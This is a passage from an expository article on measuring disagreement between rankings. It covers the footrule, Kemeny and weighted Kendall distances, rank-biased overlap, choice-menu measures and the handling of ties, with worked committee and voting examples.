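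Place-by-place betweenness rules out squared displacement, since the distances for the two steps, 2 and 2, do not add up to the total distance of 6. It still allows distances other than the footrule, such as one that counts every step between first and second place double. A case for the footrule therefore also needs the principle that a one-place move counts the same anywhere in the ranking.

Both men later worked on the pairwise version as well. In *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986) defined betweenness by pairs, and their axioms led to an extension of Kemeny's distance. Both uniqueness theorems are sound, but a committee cannot use either one to decide which kind of compromise it should care about.

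### Finding the median ranking by assignment

Under the footrule, the cost of putting an option in a given place does not depend on where the other options go. This makes the median ranking easy to find. Take the five voters again, three with ABC and two with BCA. Putting A first costs nothing for the three voters who already have it first and two places for each of the others, a total of 4. The same calculation for every option and place gives this table:

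| Option | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 2 |

A group ranking takes one number from each row and each column, and the median ranking is the choice with the smallest total. Finding it is an assignment problem, the same problem operations researchers solve when they match workers to jobs. Here each option has its smallest number in a different place, so the median ranking is ABC, with a total of 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. BAC has a total of 3 + 5 + 2 = 10.

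The cheapest places can also clash. With the nine voters who form a majority cycle, four for ABC, three for BCA and two for CAB, the costs are:

| Option | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Each option's total movement is smallest when it is placed second. Moving A up to first or C down to third adds only 1 each, while moving B either way adds at least 3. The solution is therefore ABC again, with a total of 20.

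With three options, one can check all six orders. For long lists, standard assignment algorithms can find the best order without checking every one, using only the number of voters who put each option in each place. Cook and Seiford established this method for complete rankings. When ties are possible, *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation: The Case of Ties* (1982) instead uses a branch-and-bound search, which explores groups of rankings and discards any group that cannot contain the best one.

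### Squared displacement and Borda's method

Squaring the moves changes the result for the five voters:

| Group ranking | Footrule total | Squared total |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8 | 12 |
| BAC | 10 | 10 |
| BCA | 12 | 18 |
| ACB | 14 | 22 |
| CBA | 16 | 28 |
| CAB | 20 | 30 |

ABC matches three voters exactly and is 6 from each of the other two, for a total of 12. BAC is 2 from each of the five voters, for a total of 10, so this method chooses BAC. The squared Kemeny method also chooses BAC here, but it squares each voter's whole distance from the group ranking instead of each option's move.

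Minimizing the total squared displacement always gives the order of the Borda scores. Let Rᵢ be the sum of the places that the n voters give option i, and let gᵢ be its place in the group ranking. Expanding the squares gives

total = (sum of all the voters' squared places) − 2 Σ gᵢRᵢ + n Σ gᵢ².

The voters' squared places are fixed, and so is the last term, because every strict group ranking uses each of the places 1 to m once. Only the middle term varies, and it reduces the total most when the options are ranked by their average place, so that larger sums of places get larger place numbers. A voter who puts an option in place a gives it m − a Borda points, so the option with the lowest average place has the highest Borda score. In the example, the sums are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, the Borda scores are 6, 7 and 2, and the order is BAC.

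Kendall also proposed ranking options by their average place. Tavana, LoPinto and Smither (2007), in *A Hybrid Distance-Based Ideal-Seeking Consensus Ranking Model*, describe this as the most widely used way of combining rankings, because it is simple to compute, but report that many authors consider it unstructured and ad hoc. The least-squares derivation answers part of that complaint by showing that Borda's order follows from measuring disagreement by squared displacement and seeking the smallest total.

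There is also a statistical defence. If the probability of a judge's mistakes falls with squared displacement, rather than with swap distance as in Mallows's standard model, the Borda order is the most likely correct ranking. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) uses this result to estimate the correct ranking by averaging each option's ranks. It is harder to estimate how noisy the judges are, because direct calculation becomes impractical beyond about 11 options.

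The footrule and the squared version differ as a median differs from a mean. Taken on its own, an option adds least to the footrule total when put at its median place, and least to the squared total when put at its average place. Three of the five voters put A first, so its median place is first however low the other two rank it. But its average place is 1.8, which is behind B's 1.6.

Medians often leave ties that averages would break. In an example from Tavana and colleagues, seven committee members at the Kennedy Space Center rank five projects. Ordering the projects by average place gives 3, 4, 1, 5, 2. The assignment method applied to the same rankings finds four orders, including that one, tied at a total of 44 places moved. All four put projects 3 and 4 in the top two places and project 2 last. They differ only in the order of 3 and 4 and the order of 1 and 5.

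### How far the footrule can differ from the swap distance

Persi Diaconis and the mathematician Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule is always between one and two times the swap distance:

K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

The upper bound holds because each reversed pair adds at most 2 to the footrule. The number of places an option drops equals the number of options that pass it minus the number it passes, so a reversed pair adds at most 1 for each of its two options.

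The footrule F is less than 2K when an option's moves cancel. From ABC to CBA, C passes B and B passes A, so B stays where it is, and F is 4 instead of 6. If no three options appear in completely opposite orders in the two rankings, nothing cancels and F is exactly 2K. For example, moving the last option to first place reverses m − 1 pairs and moves the options 2(m − 1) places in all. According to *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group*, the Catalan numbers count the rankings for which F equals 2K. These make up 14 of the 24 rankings of four options, but fewer than one in 200 of the rankings of ten.

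Duchin and Tapp use a construction that explains the lower bound. Any two options can swap places, and the weight of a swap is the difference between their positions, so swapping neighbours has weight 1. The smallest total weight needed to turn one ranking into another is exactly half the footrule. It cannot be smaller, because a swap of weight k reduces the remaining footrule by at most 2k.

The total need not be higher, because some exchange always moves both options towards their destinations without overshooting. One such exchange involves the lowest-placed option that still has to move down. The options now in the places from just below it through its destination cannot all belong in that stretch, because it will fill one of those places itself. None of them has to move down, so at least one must belong at or above the first option's present place, and those two can be exchanged.

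Exchanging two options k places apart reverses at most 2k − 1 pairs, namely the two options with each other and each of them with the k − 1 options in between. The footrule is twice the smallest total distance of the exchanges needed to turn one ranking into the other, so the number of reversed pairs is less than the footrule. For example, ABCD becomes DCBA by exchanging A with D, which are 3 places apart, and B with C, which are 1 place apart. The total distance is 4, half the footrule of 8, and the number of reversed pairs, or swap distance, is 6.

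The same argument shows that F exceeds K by at least the number of exchanges. In Diaconis and Graham's full result, F is at least K plus the Cayley distance, which is the smallest number of exchanges that turns one ranking into the other. F can therefore equal K only when the rankings are identical, but the two can differ by as little as one. For example, exchanging the first and last of ten options reverses 17 pairs and moves the two options 18 places in total, so K is 17 and F is 18.

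Random rankings fall between these extremes. The average footrule is (m²−1)/3 and the average swap distance is m(m−1)/4, or 33 and 22.5 for ten options. The ratio of these averages approaches 4/3 as m grows. *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) calculates F/K for every ranking of ten options and finds a standard deviation of only 0.14. The two measures are also closely correlated over random rankings, and Ekhad's *Explicit Expressions for Many mixed moments of the Number of Inversions* gives the limit of their correlation as 3/√10, or about 0.95.

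These bounds are useful because a problem can be NP-hard under one distance and quick to solve under a closely related one, as *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) notes. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, while finding the footrule's median ranking is an assignment problem, which can be solved quickly. The median ranking's total swap distance is at most its footrule total, which is at most the Kemeny ranking's footrule total because the median ranking minimizes that total. The Kemeny ranking's footrule total is at most twice its total swap distance, so a group that uses the footrule's median ranking gets at most twice the smallest possible number of pairwise disagreements. *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data* (2025) similarly uses the inequality to turn limits on the footrule for incomplete data into limits on the swap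 distance.

### Do places measure disagreement?

Measuring displacement makes the most sense when a decision depends on each option's place in the ranking. If an agency funds projects in order until the money runs out, a project that drops three places is closer to losing its funding, whichever projects overtook it. Because the footrule is a sum of each option's displacement, it also shows a committee which applicants its members disagree about most.

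Squared displacement gives extra weight to long moves. The footrule does not, though people sometimes claim this advantage for displacement in general. For example, BADCFE and BCDAEF both differ from ABCDEF on three pairs, and both have a footrule of 6. In BADCFE every option has moved one place, while in BCDAEF option A has dropped three. Only the squared displacement distinguishes them, at 6 for BADCFE and 12 for BCDAEF.

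The main objection is that an option's displacement depends on how many other options lie in between. *A general framework for distance-based consensus in ordinal ranking models* (1997) describes a common criticism that methods based on average ranks and on sums of displacements use place numbers as values. A ranking shows that a voter prefers B to C and C to A, but it does not show that the two gaps are equal.

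Under squared displacement, the order of the top two can depend on where voters put an option that has no chance of winning. Suppose the two voters out of five who submitted BCA had submitted BAC. Nobody's preference between A and B would have changed, and all five would still prefer B to C. But the sum of A's places would fall from 9 to 7, and squared displacement would give ABC instead of BAC. With the original rankings, adding near-copies of C that those two voters also place between B and A would worsen A's average place further. The footrule gives ABC in this example however many copies are added, because most voters put A first.

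Defenders of displacement can reply that the options in between matter to how much two voters disagree. A voter who moves A below B and below ten copies of C has reversed eleven comparisons, so the swap distance is 11 and the footrule is twice that, 22. Switching to pairs therefore does not remove the effect of crowding from the distance. The effect can also remain in the group ranking, since the Kemeny order of A and C in the nine-voter cycle depends on whether B is present.

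A second reply is that places carry some information about strength of preference. A voter who puts six options between B and A probably sees a larger difference between B and A than a voter who ranks the two side by side. This inference is reasonable when the list covers the range of possibilities fairly evenly. It is unreliable when somebody can add similar options on purpose, or when the list happens to contain many versions of the same thing.

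Kumar and Vassilvitskii offer a modified footrule for lists that contain near-copies. It measures each move by the total weight of the options passed instead of their number. Near-copies with small weights then add little to the distance, but someone has to choose the weights.

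## Giving some disagreements more weight than others

People sometimes want disagreements to count for less when they concern the order of near-copies or of options near the bottom of the list. A department that will make one offer cares more about the order of its first two applicants than about the order of its ninth and tenth, but exchanging either pair produces the same swap distance and the same footrule distance. Some alternative distances give different weights to positions or options. Others are based on what people would choose if only some of the options were available.

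### Weights for places

Kemeny's betweenness condition forces every swap of neighbours to have the same weight, so Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) relax it in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*. When two rankings disagree on more than one pair, their version requires distances to add up exactly through at least one ranking in between, rather than every one. They keep neutrality and allow a distance of zero between rankings whose differences do not matter.

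The distances that meet these conditions are the weighted Kendall distances. Each has a list of weights, where wᵢ is the weight of swapping the options in places i and i + 1. The distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of neighbour swaps that turns one into the other. This follows from the conditions. Neutrality means that the weight of a single swap depends only on its place. If two rankings are more than one swap apart, some other ranking lies between them, and the distance between the two is the sum of their distances to it. Splitting these distances repeatedly in the same way leaves only single swaps, whose weights add up to the full distance. The triangle inequality ensures that no other series of swaps has a smaller total weight.

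*Weighted distances between preferences* (2014) considers a wider class of functions that weight disagreements by where they occur. It finds that only the function that uses the route with the smallest total weight is a metric that generalizes Kemeny's. A function that always follows one fixed route can break the triangle inequality, because another route may have a smaller total.

For the list of the world's best cities, Farnoud and Milenkovic try weights that fall by a tenth at each place. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna at the top then counts 1, and swapping Toronto and Calgary, in fourth and fifth place, counts 0.9³, or about 0.73. (Their paper prints 0.66, which is the weight one place lower.)

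Other weights give very different measures. If only w₁ is positive, the distance shows whether two rankings have the same first choice, and the median ranking starts with whichever option has the most first places. If only w₁₀ is positive, the distance is the number of options in one ranking's top ten that are not in the other's, which would suit an agency that funds ten projects and does not care about their order.

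If the weights never increase down the list and w₁ is positive, an option that more than half of the voters put first also comes first in the group ranking. Moving that option up to first place brings the group ranking closer to each of those voters by the full weight of the move, and takes it further from any other voter by at most the same amount. Borda's method doesn't guarantee this kind of majority rule, which is why it could put B ahead of A in the example with five voters.

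### Finding the cheapest route

Under the swap distance, any series of swaps that corrects one reversed pair at a time is as short as possible. When swaps are weighted, the total depends on where each one takes place, and the number of possible series grows very quickly with the number of options.

When the weights never increase down the list, a fast way to find the minimum total weight is to move the target's first-ranked option up to first place, one swap at a time, then its second-ranked option up to second place, and so on. If swaps between first and second place have weight 2 and swaps between second and third have weight 1, turning ABC into CBA has a minimum total of 4, because moving C to first place adds 1 + 2 and then moving B to second place adds 1.

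If the weights rise and fall along the ranking, the options can't always all take their lowest-weight routes. Suppose swaps at the top, middle and bottom have weights 2, 1 and 2, and DBCA has to become ABCD. If every option could take its lowest-weight route, the total would be 7, with one swap at the top and one at the bottom. But A is moving up and needs the bottom swap first, while D is moving down and needs the top swap first, so the actual distance is 8. Such weights are plausible. Farnoud and Milenkovic note that readers of a list of a hundred cities may care about the best ten and the worst ten more than about the middle.

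The weighted footrule gives a quick estimate of the weighted Kendall distance. For each option, it adds up the weights of the steps between the option's places in the two rankings, then sums these totals over all options. The weighted Kendall distance is always between half this sum and the full sum, so in the last example it is between 5 and 10. The assignment method finds the median ranking for the weighted footrule, and that ranking's total weighted Kendall distance is at most twice the smallest possible.

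Kumar and Vassilvitskii define a distance that can be calculated without searching for a series of swaps. They give each option the average weight of the steps between its two places, or 1 if it stays where it is. For each reversed pair, they multiply the two options' averages, and the distance is the sum of these products. In comparing ABC with BCA, suppose the step between first and second place has a weight of 1 and the step between second and third has a weight of 0.5. A drops two places and averages 0.75, B gets 1 and C gets 0.5. The reversed pairs are A with B and A with C, so the distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125. Their version of the footrule gives 2.25, and the series of swaps with the lowest total weight gives 1.5.

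The formula is easy to calculate, but it does not always give a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. With these weights, the distance from ABC to CBA is 2.0625, while the distances from ABC to CAB and from CAB to CBA are 1.125 and 0.25, which add up to only 1.375. Kumar and Vassilvitskii state that the inequality holds, but their argument treats the averages as fixed weights for the options, and an option's average changes with the two rankings being compared.

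That may not matter for every use. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, ask how much a published ranking, such as a university league table, would change if its compilers had weighted their criteria differently. They adapt Kumar and Vassilvitskii's formula and don't require the triangle inequality, because they compare every alternative ranking with the same target. With place weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, swapping the first two of four universities gives a distance of 1/4, and swapping the last two gives 1/64. Anyone choosing the place weights needs to allow for the distance falling faster than the weights, which happens because the formula multiplies two averages.

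### Important options and similar options

Sometimes the options themselves differ in importance. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes early work by Shieh on software for structural engineering. Shieh compared two rankings of the same variables and wanted agreement about the most important ones to count more. Shieh concentrated on weighting each exchange by the product of the two variables' weights. If A, B and C have weights 1, 2 and 3, the distance from ABC to BCA is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. Kumar and Vassilvitskii show that this equals the ordinary swap distance after replacing each option with as many copies as its weight. Sciandra, Buscemi and Plaia, in *Item Weighted Kemeny Distance for Preference Data*, extend Kemeny's distance to options of unequal importance.

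To account for how similar options are, a distance needs a weight for each pair. Kumar and Vassilvitskii weight each reversed pair by how different its two options are. Farnoud and Milenkovic instead allow any two options to swap places, and find the series of swaps with the smallest total weight. If a swap has weight 1 for cities in the same country, 2 for other cities on the same continent and 3 otherwise, then turning Helsinki, Sydney, Vienna, Melbourne into Melbourne, Vienna, Helsinki, Sydney has a total weight of 6: Helsinki with Sydney for 3, Sydney with Melbourne for 1, and Helsinki with Vienna for 2.

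Giving less weight to exchanges between similar candidates can produce a more varied group ranking. One of their examples can be read as a hiring committee ranking two theorists, A and C, and two experimentalists, B and D. Three members submit ABCD, CBAD and DACB, each with one applicant of each kind in the top two. The Kemeny ranking is ACBD, which puts both theorists at the top. If exchanging two applicants of the same kind counts 1 and any other exchange counts 2, the median ranking is ABCD, which has one of each kind in the top two.

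As Farnoud and Milenkovic acknowledge, the drawback is that an item's position in the ranking no longer matters. Swapping Melbourne and Sydney counts as 1 whether they are adjacent or at opposite ends of the list. They suggest that an ideal distance might depend on both position and similarity, but expect it to be hard to compute.

### Overlap at each depth

Two search engines often return lists that have only some pages in common. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap, or RBO, for such lists. At each depth d, it takes the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common, A_d. It then combines these shares in a weighted average:

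RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …).

The persistence parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reader who starts at the first item continues from each item to the next. RBO is the average overlap at the depth where this reader stops. On average the reader sees 1/(1 − p) items, which is two if p is 0.5 and ten if p is 0.9.

Suppose p is 0.5. ABC and BAC have different first options but the same top two, so they overlap fully from depth 2 onwards and their RBO is 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.5. (For complete rankings of the same options, the overlap counts as full at all depths beyond the last option.) ABC and ACB differ only at depth 2, where they share one option out of two, so their RBO is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875. Subtracting each RBO from 1 gives distances of 0.5 and 0.125. With a p of 0.9, the distances are 0.1 and 0.045, so the gap between a swap at the top and one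 lower down is smaller for a more patient reader.

For complete rankings, 1 − RBO is half of a weighted footrule in which crossing the line below place d has weight (1 − p)p^(d−1)/d. It is half because, at each d, 1 − RBO counts only the options that leave the top d between one ranking and the other, while the footrule also counts the equal number that enter it. The assignment method can therefore find the median ranking for this distance too. Dividing by d gives the top places extra weight even for a very patient reader, with p close to 1. Swapping first and second place then counts about ten times as much as swapping tenth and eleventh.

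### Choosing from a random menu

Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, derive the weights from the choices that a ranking implies. For example, a committee's ranking of applicants also determines whom it would pick from any group of them still available. Baldiga and Green define the distance between two rankings as the probability that they lead to different picks from a random menu, or set of available options.

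Three options allow four menus with a real choice. These are the picks that each ranking implies:

| Ranking | A or B | A or C | B or C | A, B or C | Picks that differ from ABC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | A | B | A | 0 |
| ACB | A | A | C | A | 1 |
| BAC | B | A | B | B | 2 |
| BCA | B | C | B | B | 3 |
| CAB | A | C | C | C | 3 |
| CBA | B | C | C | C | 4 |

If all four menus are equally likely, the distance from ABC is 1/2 for BAC and 1/4 for ACB, although both are one swap away.

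This is a weighted Kendall distance. Swapping two neighbours changes the pick only from menus that contain both of them and nothing ranked higher. With three options, swapping the top two therefore has weight 2, and swapping the bottom two has weight 1. The route from ABC to CBA through BAC and BCA has a total of 5, although only four menus have more than one option, because the pick from the full menu changes twice, from A to B and then from B to C. Baldiga and Green prove that sorting by repeated passes from the bottom of the list to the top never changes the pick from any menu twice, so it finds a route with the smallest possible total.

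When all menus are equally likely, a longer list of options puts much more weight on disagreements near the top. The weight of swapping two adjacent options halves with each place down the list. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more. Swapping the first two options changes the pick from 256 of these menus, while swapping the last two changes it from only one.

Other assumptions about availability give other weights. If every menu is a pair, the distance is the share of pairs that two rankings reverse, as in Kemeny's method. If every option is always available, only first place matters. Suppose instead that each option is available with probability q, independently of the rest. A swap of places i and i + 1 then matters only if both options are available and the i − 1 options above them are not, which has probability q²(1 − q)^(i−1). The weights for the list of cities, which fall by a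 tenth at each place, would fit options that are available only one time in ten. Job applicants are usually available more often than that, so their weights should fall much faster.

Counting choices from menus of more than two options can change the group ranking. In one of Baldiga and Green's examples, 49 per cent of a population rank the options ABC, 48 per cent CBA and 3 per cent BCA. Majorities prefer B to C and both to A, so the Kemeny ranking is BCA, and the group picks B from the full menu although only 3 per cent of its members would. If the three pairs and the full menu are equally likely, choosing by the ranking ABC matches a random member's pick 49.75 per cent of the time, compared with 49.5 per cent for CBA and 39.25 per cent for BCA. A defender of majority rule can reply that B would beat either rival in a direct vote, and that a group split between A and C may need such a compromise.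 The two sides disagree about whether a vote among three options should count as evidence separate from the votes on pairs.

### Weighting menus and options together

Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, combine menus with weights for the options. Whenever two rankings pick different options from a menu, their distance adds the importance of the two picks and multiplies the result by a weight for the size of the menu:

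d = Σ β_k (μ(x) + μ(y)).

The sum covers the menus where the two rankings have different top options, x and y. Here μ measures an option's importance, and β_k is the weight for menus of k options.

If all options are equally important, the menu weights determine the place weights. With four options and an importance of one half for each, w₁ = β₂ + 2β₃ + β₄, w₂ = β₂ + β₃, and w₃ = β₂. If no β is negative, the place weights cannot increase down the list, and the drop from w₁ to w₂ must be at least as large as the drop from w₂ to w₃. A committee that wants weights of 3, 3 and 1 therefore cannot justify them by the menus it might face. An agency that puts all the weight on the line between funded and unfunded projects cannot justify its weights this way either, unless it funds only one project.

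Aveni and colleagues derive their distance without assuming neutrality. They keep the relaxed form of betweenness and add two conditions on swaps of neighbouring options. Proportionality requires that if swapping A and B counts twice as much at the top as further down, the same is true of swapping C and D. Additivity requires that, at any given place, swapping A with B and C with D has the same total weight as swapping A with C and B with D. The weight of a swap is then the sum of two numbers, one for each option swapped.

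Additivity is hard to accept if similarity between alternatives matters. Suppose A and B are nearly identical, and so are C and D. Swapping A with B and C with D should then count for very little, while swapping A with C and B with D should count for a lot.

When the β weights are non-negative, pairs have positive weight and every option has positive importance, the group rule respects Condorcet winners only if menus of three or more options have no weight. The rule still puts first any option that more than half of the voters rank first, and it satisfies consistency for whole rankings.

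People may also choose in ways that no ranking describes, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. A choice function records what someone would pick from every menu, possibly several options or none. In 2008 Christian Klamler proposed a distance between choice functions that counts, menu by menu, the options that only one of the two people picks. He gave five axioms that were supposed to be satisfied by this distance alone.

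Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2024), in *Christian Klamler's "A distance measure for choice functions"*, show that Klamler's five axioms do not single out the distance that weights all disagreements equally. One axiom says that adding the same options to both people's picks from a menu should leave the distance unchanged. But if one person picks A and B and the other picks C and D, they differ on four options, and adding B and C to both sets leaves them differing on only two. Limiting the axiom to options that neither person has already picked fixes this, but infinitely many other distances still satisfy all five axioms, because disagreements can be weighted differently on menus of different sizes. Carpentiere and colleagues restore uniqueness by requiring the smallest disagreement on each menu to count as 1, so the corrected theorem assumes equal weights.

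### Where the weights come from

An objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the weights, since the rankings do not contain them, and a person who has already seen the votes could choose weights that favour a particular option. Farnoud and Milenkovic give an example with seven voters and five options in which two sets of weights, neither obviously unreasonable, produce different winners. Option 4 wins if each place weight is two thirds of the one above it, but option 1 wins if the ratio is one third.

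The objection is weaker against weights for pairs of options. Bhattacharya and Gravel's result implies that changing those weights can alter the group ranking only when the majorities form a cycle or tie.

Defenders of unequal weights can reply that equal weights are also a choice. In Baldiga and Green's terms, using equal weights amounts to assuming that the group will only ever choose between two options at a time. Someone who thinks the top of a ranking matters more also has a reason to reject the betweenness condition in Kemeny's theorem, so the theorem does not settle the matter. Equal weights do have the practical advantage that nobody can adjust them to get a preferred result. A group that uses unequal weights can get some of the same protection by choosing them before anyone votes.

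Data can help in choosing the weights. For search results, Farnoud and Milenkovic suggest using how often people click on each place and how errors affect traffic. For voting, they recommend experiments on how people value different places and how much people mind errors at each place when comparing their own ranking with another. Records of how far people read down a list could provide a value for p in rank-biased overlap, and a department could estimate q from how often its past applicants were still available when it made an offer. In bioinformatics, researchers have set the weights using training data and checked them on data they had held back.

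The right data for setting weights depends on what the weights are for. Clicks measure attention, and people may click on the first result partly because it is first. Click rates are therefore a good guide to how much traffic swapping two results would redirect, but a poor guide to how much better one result is than the other.

Sometimes a swap matters only if it changes a decision based on the ranking. In an example from Chen and Jagadish, a university admits the top ten applicants and gives scholarships to the top three. Their priority distance sets a penalty for changing each decision and uses the largest penalty that applies. Swapping first and second place changes neither decision, so the distance is 0. Swapping third and fourth changes who gets a scholarship, and swapping tenth and eleventh changes who gets in. The cutoffs determine which swaps are penalized, but the university still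 has to judge how much worse it is to change an admission than a scholarship.

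## Ties and unranked options

Suppose five people, A to E, apply for a job. One committee member ranks A first, B second and C third, and leaves out D and E. Another ranks A first and E second, and leaves out the rest. They disagree about the order of B and E. Whether they disagree about B and C is less clear, because only one of them has put those two in order. A voter who puts neither of two options above the other may think they are equally good, may have a preference that the ballot did not record, or may never have compared them.

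### Strong and weak disagreements

Duchin and Tapp call it a strong disagreement when two rankings put a pair of options in opposite orders, and a weak disagreement when one ranking orders the pair and the other ties it. If unranked options count as tied for last place, the two members' rankings are ABC(DE) and AE(BCD), with tied options in parentheses. Their ten pairs compare as follows:

| Pairs | In ABC(DE) | In AE(BCD) | Disagreement |
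|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C, D and E | A higher | A higher | none |
| B with E, C with E | E lower | E higher | 2 strong |
| B with C, B with D, C with D | ordered | tied | 3 weak |
| D with E | tied | E higher | 1 weak |

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, introduced a penalty p, between 0 and 1, for a pair that one list orders and the other leaves out altogether. In 2006 Fagin and several co-authors extended the idea to rankings with ties anywhere. The distance is

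strong disagreements + p × weak disagreements.

The distance between the two committee members' rankings is 2 if p is 0, 4 if p is 1/2 and 6 if p is 1. Fagin and colleagues call p = 0 optimistic, because it penalizes a pair only when the lists certainly conflict, and p = 1/2 neutral. Setting p to 1/2 gives the Kemeny distance.

The triangle inequality fails if p is less than 1/2, as an example with two options shows. The distance from AB to BA is 1, and the route through a tie has length p + p. If p is 1/4, that route has length 1/2, which is shorter than the direct distance. If p is at least 1/2, the route is at least as long as the direct distance. The other combinations all satisfy the inequality. From AB to a tie, for example, the direct distance is p and the route through BA is 1 + p. So when p is at least 1/2, the inequality holds for every pair of options, and therefore also for the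 totals.

Cicirello (2019), in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, restates the general result from 2006 that the distance is a metric for p from 1/2 to 1 and a "near metric" for smaller positive values. A near metric can break the triangle inequality only by a limited factor, here 1/(2p). When p is 1/4, for example, the direct distance between two rankings is at most twice the length of any route through other rankings. When p is 0, the ranking AB and a tie between A and B are at distance 0 even though they are different rankings.

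These results assume a fixed set of options. Nobody has a complete list of the pages a search engine could return, so Fagin and colleagues compare two lists using only the pages that appear on at least one of them. This can break the triangle inequality even when p is 1/2. For example, the lists AB and CD are then 5 apart, but AB is only 1 from AC, and AC is only 2 from CD. If A, B, C and D are the fixed set of options, the two shorter distances become 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Fagin and colleagues still found the comparisons informative. Using the top 50 results for 750 queries, they found very similar lists from AOL Search and MSN Search, which were competitors but got part of their data from the same supplier.

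### What a penalty of one half means

Duchin and Tapp show that the Kemeny distance between two rankings is the average number of reversed pairs when one random order of the options is used to break the ties in both. A pair ranked in opposite orders always adds 1, while a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1 half the time. A pair tied in both adds nothing, because the same random order settles it in both. If a separate random order were used for each ranking, a ranking with ties would have a positive average distance from itself.

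Cicirello points out that when rankings contain ties, the distance is no longer a number of swaps. For example, exchanging A with C and then B with D turns (AB)(CD) into (CD)(AB) in two swaps, but the two rankings order four pairs oppositely. Duchin and Tapp instead use steps that merge two neighbouring groups of tied options or split one group into two. If the two groups have r and s options, the step has weight rs/2, or one half for each pair that becomes tied or untied. Merging all four options into one group and then splitting it into (CD)(AB) has a total weight of 2 + 2 = 4, which matches the four reversed pairs.

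The penalty p also affects how easily ties get into the group ranking. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, use an example in which 51 of 100 voters prefer A to B and the other 49 prefer B to A. Ranking A first gives a total distance of 49, while a tie gives 100p. If p is 1/2, the tie's total is 50, so A comes first. If p were 1/4, the total would be 25, and A would need more than 75 supporters to come first. Some methods use a p of 1, which makes a tie a poor compromise. If one voter ranks A first and another ranks B first, the tie has a total of 2, while either strict order has a total of 1.

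If all voters submit strict rankings, there is always a best group ranking without ties under the Kemeny distance. Romano and colleagues show this by arranging a set of tied options in some order and then in the reverse order. At least one of the two orders is as good as the tie.

The result can be very different when voters submit ties. Considered alone, a pair of options is best left tied if the number of voters who tie it is greater than the difference between the numbers who prefer each option. Romano and colleagues analysed bids by 201 reviewers on 613 papers submitted to a 2015 conference. Most reviewers had put most papers in the same category, so the only median ranking was a tie among all 613. An organizer who needs a usable list has to limit the ties in advance, for example by requiring the top ten papers to be in strict order.

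### The Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance, which Douglas Critchlow studied for rankings in 1985, uses the worst case instead of an average. It treats a ranking with ties as the set of all strict rankings that breaking the ties could produce. The distance between two such sets is the largest swap distance from any ranking in either set to the nearest ranking in the other.

For the committee members, the worst case is to break the ties in AE(BCD) as AEDCB, which is 5 swaps from ABCED, the nearest ranking obtained by breaking the tie in ABC(DE). In the other direction, the worst case is to break the tie in ABC(DE) as ABCDE, which is 3 swaps from the nearest ranking, AEBCD. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 5, which lies between the Kemeny distance of 4 and the total of 6 when p is 1.

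The Hausdorff distance can be computed without listing the strict rankings. *Partial rankings* (2018) divides the weak disagreements into pairs tied only in the first ranking and pairs tied only in the second. The distance is the number of strong disagreements plus the larger of these two numbers, here 2 + 3 = 5. Only the larger number is added because, in the worst case, all of one ranking's ties are broken against the other ranking, whose own ties can then be broken to match and so add nothing.

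The Hausdorff distance is a metric, and it suits a cautious reader who thinks that ties may hide real preferences. Its drawback is that the smaller of the two counts of weak disagreements has no effect. If the first member ranked E above D, as the second does, one weak disagreement would disappear and the Kemeny distance would fall from 4 to 3.5, but the Hausdorff distance would stay at 5.

### Emond and Mason's correction to tau-b

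Kendall's tau-b extends his correlation coefficient to rankings with ties. It subtracts the number of strong disagreements from the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same strict order, then divides the result by √(TU), where T is the number of pairs that the first ranking orders strictly and U is the number that the second does.

In 2002 Edward Emond and David Mason argued that this formula has serious flaws. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield, 2018) repeats one of them, that a ranking that ties everything has a correlation of 0/0 with itself. Another flaw is that subtracting tau-b from 1 gives a distance that violates the triangle inequality. The distances from ABC to A(BC) and from A(BC) to ACB are each about 0.18, but the distance from ABC to ACB is about 0.67.

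Emond and Mason's replacement, tau-x, changes how ties are scored. For each option X and each other option Y, a ranking scores 1 if X is above Y or tied with it, and −1 if X is below Y. A tied pair therefore scores 1 in both directions, whereas tau-b gives it 0. Multiplying the two rankings' scores, adding the products and dividing by m(m−1) gives

τₓ = 1 − 4K/(m(m−1)),

where K is now the Kemeny distance. This is the formula that gives Kendall's tau for strict rankings, so the ranking with the highest average tau-x is again the Kemeny ranking. For the two committee members, tau-x is 1 − 16/20, or 0.2. In the example that breaks tau-b, the two shorter distances become 1/3 each and add up to the direct distance of 2/3.

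Tau-b still has an advantage in some cases. The rankings A(BC) and (BC)A disagree on both of the pairs that they order strictly, and tau-b is −1. Tau-x is −1/3, because it counts the shared tie between B and C as agreement. That is reasonable if both voters have decided that B and C are equally good, but harder to defend if neither voter looked closely at B and C.

### What a blank means

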